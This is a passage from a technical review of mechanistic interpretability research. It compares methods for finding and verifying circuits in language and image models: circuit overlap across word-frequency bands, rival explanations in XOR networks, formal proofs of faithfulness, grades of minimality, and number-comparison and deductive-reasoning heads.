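Two circuits can also have different edges and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. The model sees five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and has to produce the sixth. The study used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three searches per model for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control gave 75 circuits.

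In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, so two of equal size would share just over half their edges. Circuits from the same band had an index of 0.39, barely higher, so most of the difference between bands came from noise in the search.

To test whether the remaining difference mattered, the researchers started with a core of edges that the search had selected in all five conditions, then added the edges it had selected for only one band. Edges specialized for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others, while the same number of random edges added only 1 point. In the other models, the added edges helped other bands 81% to 96% as much as their own.

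The researchers also checked whether their method could detect separate mechanisms when they exist. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token indicates whether to copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Edges specific to one of these rules gave no benefit on the other, so the method did detect the difference.

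Such comparisons should keep only the edges in the circuit. In the largest Pythia model, keeping every outgoing edge of the core's components raised the core's accuracy by 85 percentage points. A test that kept those extra edges would make almost any circuit seem to transfer.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The two papers agree where their tasks are most alike, although they seem to reach opposite conclusions. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, all nine pairs of circuits for the repeated-sequence task, which closely resembles the Pythia copying task, transferred in both directions. Adding a third person to a sentence may require new steps, unlike using rarer words in a copying task.

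The papers differ somewhat on whether overlap predicts transfer. Within each Pythia model, overlap and transfer were nearly unrelated. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, pairs in which neither circuit transferred had the lowest median Jaccard index (0.45), and in Qwen both overlap and transfer decreased as the positions of the queried objects got further apart. But the median index was nearly the same for pairs that transferred one way (0.55) and pairs that transferred both ways (0.54).

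The two papers differ mainly in how they interpret a failed transfer. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The first paper would probably count this as one-way transfer and possible evidence of different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes it to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words.

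Circuit size cannot explain the failures in the first paper in the same way, because all its circuits contained 5% of the edges. For the 93 pairs with at least one failure, a researcher could add the edges found for only one version and see whether they help both versions equally. If they do, the failure probably reflects missing edges rather than a different mechanism.

A successful transfer can also hide differences. Each edge in the Pythia circuits is either present at every token position or absent from all of them, so two bands that used the same edge at different positions would look alike. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues in which the same indirect-object head carried different internal signals for different sentence templates, so a head can keep its general role while the details of its computation change.

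### Rival circuits in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined whether the usual tests can single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. With two inputs and one output, it had 18 connections, which gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible subsets of connections.

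Many different subsets reproduced XOR perfectly when run alone. Each of these circuits also had several valid interpretations, because the researchers could match its neurons to logic gates in more than one way.

Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit also produced rival explanations. XOR can be computed in different ways, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons matching each one's intermediate values. Both algorithms passed the interchange interventions perfectly, each in several places in the network.

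In the XOR network, the explanations conflict about what the network computes. This is a more serious problem than the one in the Pythia models, where the circuits had different edges but seemed to perform the same computation. Nobody has checked every candidate in a language model, so the extent of such conflicts there is unknown.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the possibility that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. They also consider stricter criteria for those who want a single explanation, and describe a framework that requires several kinds of evidence to agree. Philosophers of science often accept multiple explanations of the same thing when these serve different purposes or use different levels of detail. That doesn't resolve the XOR case, because the researchers kept both the purpose and the type of simplification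 fixed.

A removal test can rule out some rival circuits. Méloux and colleagues tested circuits for sufficiency, by measuring how well they reproduced the network's behaviour. If two sufficient circuits have no components in common, neither is necessary, as with the two heads in the OR arrangement. So if removing a circuit destroys the behaviour, every other sufficient circuit must include at least one of its components, assuming that adding components to a sufficient circuit never stops it from working. In the Pythia models, removing any of the 75 circuits eliminated almost all correct answers, which is consistent with the circuits sharing a common core.

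Passing both tests doesn't make a circuit unique, since other circuits that pass may share one essential component with it and differ in everything else. It is therefore more accurate to say "a circuit for the task" than "the circuit", and to state the search method and the prompts. Repeated searches can show which parts are stable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that most of the searches select.

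### Proving that a circuit matches the model

All the tests so far use a finite set of prompts and replacement values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit stays close to the full model over a continuous range of inputs. They use image networks, where a range is easy to define as every image whose pixels differ from a given image's by at most ε. For every input z in the range, the circuit's output f_C and the full model's output f_G must satisfy

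| f_C(z) − f_G(z) | ≤ δ

where δ is the largest difference they allow. In the classification networks, they apply this to the logit of the correct class. To check it, they connect a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A program called a verifier then calculates bounds on the outputs, which can prove that no input in the range breaks the limit.

They compared this method with an ordinary search that checked each circuit only on the original images, usually three at a time:

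| Network's task | Components | Average circuit size, ordinary search | Ordinary circuits that hold over the range | Average circuit size, proved | Average time for proved search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
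| Steering on a runway | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits are only slightly larger, but the guarantee covers only small changes to a few images. For digits and everyday objects, the correct class's logit can still differ by up to 2. When Hadad and colleagues raised the maximum pixel change for digits from 0.01 to 0.05, the average proved circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so a circuit that must hold over a wide enough range may be nearly the whole network.

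Their second guarantee requires the circuit to stay close to the model when the other components are given any replacement values that some input in the range could produce. Of the circuits they found using zeros or means, only 33% to 63% met this standard, depending on the network. The guarantee makes the choice of replacement value much less arbitrary, but the researcher still has to choose the range.

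### Four kinds of smallest circuit

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four grades of minimality, which they illustrate with a network that takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. The network has six components: v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0. Its output is the XOR of all six, which is x₂ because v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅.

| Grade | Requirement for a circuit that works | Example |
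|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | All six components, because v₁ is essential but v₆ is not |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as their example of the first grade, but that circuit is also locally minimal. The third row shows why removing one component at a time is not enough. In the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃, removing either v₂ or v₃ breaks the result, but removing both leaves v₁, which works. The fourth row shows that a circuit may not be the smallest even if no component or group of components can be removed from it. Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion differs from these grades because a head meets it if removing that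 head matters once some other heads have been removed.

Stronger guarantees of minimality take more tests. With 72 components, a search can find a quasi-minimal circuit in 7 tests and a locally minimal one in at most 2,628. Finding the smallest circuit by checking every subset could take 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹ tests. Méloux and colleagues, citing a complexity analysis by Adolfi and colleagues, say that listing every circuit in a complex model is computationally intractable. In Hadad and colleagues' setting, each test can also be slow, because exact verification of these networks is NP-hard and no known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly.

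If adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, a property called monotonicity, a single pass through the components is always enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. The pass removes each component that the circuit can work without.

Monotonicity also allows a search for the smallest circuit through "blocking sets", groups of components whose removal breaks the full model. Every working circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest set that does so is the smallest working circuit. In the AND arrangement, each head alone is a blocking set, so the circuit needs both. In the OR arrangement, the only minimal blocking set is the pair, so either head is enough. Finding that smallest set is an NP-complete problem, but existing software often solves it efficiently. Hadad and colleagues considered blocking sets of up to three neurons in the digit network,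 which gave a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. In some cases, the circuit they found matched that limit.

Hadad and colleagues prove that their two guarantees together produce monotonicity if the range of replacement values includes the range of inputs and any mixture of component values from different inputs also counts as possible. Ordinary faithfulness tests on language models lack monotonicity. In the earlier example with heads X, Y and Z, X alone matched the model exactly, but adding Y raised the score to 167%.

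### The same task in other models

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, compared how six models answer questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" All six were at least 98% accurate, and the contrast prompts swapped the two numbers. In four Qwen models, activation patching picked out one or two attention heads at a similar depth:

| Model | Layers | Main heads | Depth |
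|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17.1 and 17.11 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24.5 and 24.7 | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22.5 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18.5 | 64% |

In Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers also found an earlier head, 20.12, that influences both main heads. One main head contributes most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other to a neuron that promotes "No". Adding or subtracting each main head's principal direction of variation shifted the model's preference steadily and often reversed its answer. Patching gave similar results for numbers with two, four and eight digits.

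Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the main heads create the "greater than" signal rather than pass on an existing one. Their evidence is that the two answers separate along the residual stream's two largest directions of variation after layer 24 but not before it. This evidence is weaker than the patching results, because an earlier signal could lie along a direction with less variation.

In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the relevant information appears earlier and is spread over more components, so equally accurate models can use different mechanisms. One model from each of these families is too few to tell whether the difference is typical of the family. Part of Llama's difference may come from how it tokenizes numbers, since the reported token positions imply that it splits a four-digit number into two tokens, while the Qwen models use four.

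The circuits in the Qwen models have heads with similar roles, though the positions and number of those heads vary. Kim and colleagues found similar suppression in several model families, but in Qwen it occurred at a different token position. A researcher can therefore use a known circuit as a hypothesis about another model, but has to find the heads and repeat the ablations in that model.

### Longer reasoning

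Most of these circuits produce a single token, but Nguyen and colleagues studied models that write out a chain of deductions. They first looked for the tokens where the models' predictions were least certain. Most of these tokens marked one of three decisions: which premise to use, whether to stop adding premises, and which rule to apply. The rest were mainly formatting or steps with an obvious continuation.

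For each decision, Nguyen and colleagues ranked attention heads by patching and tested the top 3% on new problems in three prompt formats. Restoring these heads' values in a contrast run recovered nearly all of the logit difference for choosing premises and rules, and about 60% to 85% for deciding when to stop. The heads that read facts and rules from the problem were in earlier layers, and most groups of them recovered much less. They suggest that many heads read the same information and can replace one another.

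The patching tests supplied the correct reasoning up to each decision, so a mistake at one step could not affect the next. They also left the rest of the model running, which makes them weaker than a test of the circuit alone. The ablations described earlier covered complete chains, because the selected heads stayed at zero while the model wrote its whole answer. The study therefore provides evidence of necessity for whole chains, but evidence of sufficiency only for individual decisions. Even without ablation, Llama-3.1-8B got only about half of the reasoning steps right on the researchers' own problems, and Qwen3-8B about 65%.

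Nguyen and colleagues also looked for heads that follow an overall strategy, such as exploring all the nearby conclusions before going deeper. The effects of these heads were weaker and varied more between models and prompts. This is an important gap because choosing a strategy may matter more in a long chain of reasoning than in a short one.

The range of models and tasks in these studies is limited:

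| Study | Size of models | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* | 124 million to 8 billion parameters | One answer token |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters | One answer token |
| Hadad and colleagues | 8 to 72 components | One image, no text |
| Bhardia and colleagues | 1.7 to 9 billion parameters | "Yes" or "No" |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 4 to 30 billion parameters | Written deductions from 8 to 18 facts and rules |

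The longest chains in Nguyen and colleagues' own problems have fewer than 18 steps if each rule is used at most once. None of the five studies tests a free-form chain of thought thousands of tokens long or a model with more than 30 billion parameters, and none proves a guarantee for any language model.
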